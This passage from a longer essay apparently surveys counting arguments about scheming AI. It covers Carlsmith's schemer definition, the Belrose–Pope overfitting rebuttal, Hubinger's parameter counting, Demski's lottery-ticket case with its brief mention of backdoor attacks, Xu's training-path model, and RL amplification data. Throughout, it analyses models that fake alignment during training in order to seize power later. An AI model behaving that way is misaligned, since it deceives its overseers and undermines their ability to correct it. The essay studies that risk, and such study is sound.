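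Another commenter sketched a reason why simple functions might have a lower λ in neural networks. Suppose the data come from a network with three hidden neurons and we train one with four. If the fourth neuron has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, it can switch off and add at most 1/2 to λ, instead of the 5.5 it would add if all eleven weights mattered. The same redundancy makes simple functions common in random networks.

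Skalse accepts that λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks, and he and Murfet both expect the theory to be useful for studying sudden changes during training. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how much the theory helps explain generalization. Another commenter thought the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling got too little attention in the debate, and argued that this difference is needed to explain why networks sometimes memorize modular addition when a general solution is available.

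## Counting arguments about scheming AI

Some predictions about advanced AI start from the number of goals that a trained system could have, and the best known of these concern scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a model that understands its training process and aims for high reward (the score that determines which behaviour training strengthens) in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Many researchers call this deceptive alignment. A schemer would try to pass the same tests as an honest model, so its behaviour in training might not reveal the scheming.

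Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at roughly 25% for a model that is trained with standard methods, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than a human.

### The argument and its weakest premise

Suppose we reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is a single attempt at a task. The counting argument then runs as follows:

1. Several kinds of model would get high reward. Some want gold coins, some want a thing that nearly always comes with gold coins, some want reward itself, and some are schemers.
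2. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
3. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or spreading happiness, provided that scheming is a good way to achieve it.
4. More of the possible high-reward models are therefore schemers.
5. Training selects among high-reward models roughly in proportion to their number.
6. Training therefore probably produces a schemer.

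Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts premise 5. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't infer much about where Bob ate without knowing which food he prefers. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many possible routes to scheming are a reason to take scheming seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it.

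Premise 5 resembles the volume hypothesis, but it counts goals instead of measuring volume in weight space. One goal may correspond to far more weight settings than another. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals, about 10^30, for every goal that is not schemer-like. In the small networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled, the prior probabilities of individual functions may differ by 39 orders of magnitude, which would be enough to outweigh that ratio.

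Carlsmith also points out that if each step of gradient descent halved the set of possible goals, 100 steps would cancel an advantage of 2^100. This works only if the two kinds of model get different rewards. Carlsmith expects them to, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning about its long-term plans and watch for chances to act on them, which could lower its reward.

### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

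In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied with a parallel argument about overfitting, where a network fits its training data but fails on new data. Far more functions overfit than generalize, so by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce an overfit network.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these gets more than half of the other problems right, yet real networks generalize on this task.

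The absence of overfitting is a strong objection to arguments that count functions, since functions are far from equally probable even in random networks. But a schemer can also generalize well, because it has good reason to answer new test questions correctly. Carlsmith replied that the absence of overfitting is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also makes schemers less likely.

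Belrose and Pope suggest that one such bias favours functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. Teney and colleagues found a preference for smooth functions in random ReLU networks and transformers. Training can overcome this preference when examples reward a sudden switch, but a schemer would switch in situations that training never covered.

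Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any. They consider a defence that applies the principle only to fundamental causes. That defence would help the counting argument if an AI had a separate "goal slot" that explained the rest of its behaviour. They think training is unlikely to produce one, because keeping a general planning system ready for any possible goal is inefficient. They see talk of an AI's goals as mostly a way to summarize its behaviour.

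In "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify an estimate that low without positive evidence about what training produces.

### Functions, programs or weights

Evan Hubinger, whose work on deceptive alignment had helped popularize the argument, replied that one should count parameter settings or algorithms, not functions. He argued that this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalize.

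Suppose we use a random 100-bit program to fit points that lie on a straight line. If drawing the line takes only 20 bits, the other 80 can take any value, so 2^80 programs draw it. Suppose a complicated curve takes 90 bits, and one in 2^30 of these curves fits the points. Then up to 2^60 of these curves fit, each drawn by 2^10 programs, for a total of up to 2^70 programs. About a thousand times as many programs draw the line as draw all the complicated curves that fit.

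A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay applied the same reasoning to goals. A program that leaves its goal unspecified is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, so more of its bits are free. Carlsmith considers a model with 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. If specifying the right one takes 50 bits, and a schemer could have nearly any of them as its goal, schemers have an advantage of about 2^50, or 10^15. But if the reasoning needed for scheming takes 60 extra bits, the odds become about 1,000 to 1 against schemers.

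Carlsmith guesses that, for a scheming AI, the disadvantage of extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. Both effects are tiny in a network with a trillion parameters, and nobody has measured either.

Hubinger said he usually thinks of the argument as counting infinite strings of bits. Belrose objected that this describes Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every possible program and favours short ones. No computer can carry it out, and gradient descent works very differently. Belrose also rejected the assumption that there is a definite fact about which algorithm a network runs, beyond its weights and the function it computes.

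Hubinger was willing to count actual weight settings but thought researchers don't yet understand them well enough to do so. Belrose replied that if these settings are weighted by the initialization distribution, the argument no longer relies on the principle of indifference. Whether more of them produce schemers is then an empirical question.

We can avoid the dispute about algorithms by defining scheming in terms of behaviour, such as what a model does when it has a real chance to seize power. The functions that meet this definition have a definite total probability under P_B, but we can't work it out by counting goals. Their total probability under P_OPT could also be different.

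*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to make the related point that "random" has no definite meaning until we specify how the choice is made. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side is 1/3 if we choose its endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

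One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare in almost any reasonable space, including the space of all weight settings of a huge transformer. The essay's author replied that most DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would probably not give it legs, yet evolution made legs common. We can't infer how strong selection will be from rarity in the space of possibilities.

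### Are schemers too rare at initialization to matter?

One can also argue the opposite, that scheming is too improbable for training to produce. A schemer needs a long-term goal, an understanding of its training and the ability to plan, and a random network has none of these.

But induction heads are also practically absent from random networks, and training routinely produces them. When we ask what a highly capable model will be like, we already assume that training has produced planning and an understanding of the world, despite their rarity at initialization. So the useful comparison is between schemers and equally capable models that don't scheme.

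The need for several parts could still make scheming less likely. An incomplete plan to deceive may earn no reward, or may lower it, in which case gradient descent would not favor completing the plan. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton lists four properties that a deceptive model would need and estimates the probability of deceptive alignment at below 1%. Such estimates depend on how likely each property is in a capable model, which we can't infer from its rarity at initialization.

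### Could a deceptive subnetwork exist from the start?

Demski (2021), in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the lottery ticket hypothesis. Suppose T is the real training process. Someone could design another process, T′, that produces the same behaviour on T's examples but harmful behaviour elsewhere. Researchers do something similar in backdoor attacks, altering training data so that a network misbehaves when its input contains a chosen trigger. If training only selects subnetworks that already exist, the subnetwork that T′ would select must be present when T begins. It performs well on T's examples, so those examples provide no basis for rejecting it.

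Demski first made this argument against one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but then became less sure. The argument could undermine plans that assume a network starts out honest and only needs to be kept honest throughout training.

One reply was that T′ may create the deception instead of finding it. The subnetwork could start out merely trainable and become deceptive only because T′ rewards harmful behaviour. Demski agreed that this fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis. It fits less well with the tangent-space version, in which the candidate functions are fixed at initialization.

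In a further exchange about that version, in *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, a commenter suggested that training discards the candidates that score badly and picks at random from the rest, most of which would be deceptive. This reintroduces premise 5 of the counting argument. The essay's author agreed that this would be more worrying, but noted that a rock "contains" many deceptive agents in the same sense, since we could describe it as a mixture of computations that includes them.

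The existence theorems for random subnetworks support the comparison with the rock because they apply to both honest and deceptive targets. The assumption that training searches among separate subnetworks is also doubtful, because Martinelli and colleagues made winning tickets fail by changing the rest of the network.

Another commenter on Demski's essay argued that a model must already be fairly good at deception before deception helps it. A weak tendency to lie would produce bad lies, which training would correct. If so, training might remove a weak deceptive tendency but strengthen a well-developed one.

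### Which develops first, the goal or the understanding?

Xu (2020), in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, combines the counting argument with an account of the path training takes. Early on, the model pursues a proxy, a goal that only roughly matches the intended one. At first, correcting the proxy improves performance a great deal. Once the two goals agree in 99% of cases, further correction yields roughly 99% less benefit. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, including its own training, because this knowledge helps with many tasks.

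If the model understands its training before its goal is correct, it can start performing well for strategic reasons. Its mistaken goal then no longer causes errors, so training stops correcting it. In Xu's numerical example, this happens at step 125, long before the model has a reliable representation of the intended goal. Xu chose the learning curves by hand, so the example shows only that this order is possible.

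The result depends on how quickly the mismatch between the two goals shrinks compared with how soon the model begins to deceive. Suppose the mismatch shrinks as e^(−t/100), where t is the number of steps. If the model begins to deceive at step 300, about 5% of the initial mismatch remains, compared with about 0.005% if it begins at step 1,000.

Xu also considers what could prevent deception. A model that cares only about the current episode has no reason to protect its goal for later. Training on examples chosen to expose the proxy could correct it faster, though these examples also reward a deceptive model for understanding what its trainers want. Carlsmith thinks such training would help most before the model understands its situation, because until then a schemer-like goal lowers reward whenever it makes the model perform worse.

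This account matters most if different training paths lead to different results. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) calls this high path dependence. With low path dependence, training converges on much the same simple solution however it begins. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because Mingard and colleagues had found that training and random sampling often give similar results, but expected scheming by default in either case.

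Mingard and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from small classification tasks, and Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment supports the opposite conclusion. We can't infer from either result how often a large model's goals would depend on the path its training takes.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Experiments that start from random weights are only partly relevant to scheming. A language model first learns to predict text (pretraining), and developers then train it further on human feedback or on tasks with checkable answers. Goals that could motivate scheming would probably form during or after pretraining. The later stages start from a model that already understands a great deal about people, plans and deception.

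Rarity then means a low probability of producing a certain kind of output. *F-GRPO* (2026) defines a model's success probability on a prompt as the chance that a sampled response is correct, and we can define the probability of a scheming response in the same way. That probability may be far higher than the chance that random weights form a schemer, because pretraining text describes many people who deceive others for later gain.

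Reinforcement learning makes the responses that earn more reward more likely. Belrose and Pope note that this amounts to Bayesian inference when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The ideal result is

P_new(y) ∝ P_base(y) e^(r(y)/β)

where y is a response, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, the odds of a correct answer rise about 22,000-fold. A success rate of 0.1% becomes 96%, while a rate of one in a million becomes only 2%. Two responses with the same reward keep their relative odds, as two functions that fit the data do under P_B.

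Real training can reward a response only after the model produces it. If a response has a one-in-a-million probability and the model makes 16 attempts per batch, the response appears in about one batch in 62,500. Training could still make the response more common indirectly, by rewarding other responses that rely on the same internal circuits.

Researchers test how far reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its existing abilities by giving the starting model many attempts at each problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found that trained models solved more maths problems when both models had few attempts, but that the starting models solved more when both had tens or hundreds. Training had made the models more likely to produce some solutions and less likely to produce others.

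*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clear exception in a model that writes formal specifications for programs. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 96.3% of 300 problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 85.7% before. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. It also solved more problems with eight attempts at each than the starting model did with 256.

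If the starting model failed all 256 attempts at a problem, its success rate on that problem was probably below about 1.2%. The experiment therefore shows that training can make uncommon solutions much more common, but those solutions may have been far less rare than one in a million to begin with.

The opposite result in *What Broke & Why* (2026) is weaker evidence. Reinforcement learning raised a model's first-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, that drop would be a single problem.

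Training can also greatly reduce the variety of a model's responses. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), 16 responses to a maths problem had an average of 15.6 different openings before reinforcement learning and 3.2 afterwards. But a behaviour that the starting model already shows doesn't always become common. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that some models already checked their own work before reinforcement learning, which did not always make them do it much more often.

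All these experiments rewarded the behaviour they measured or something closely related to it. Scheming is different because an honest model that does the task equally well gets the same reward. Under the formula above, scheming responses that start out a million times rarer than honest ones and earn the same reward remain a million times rarer. With β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.5 for scheming would leave them only about 7,000 times rarer.
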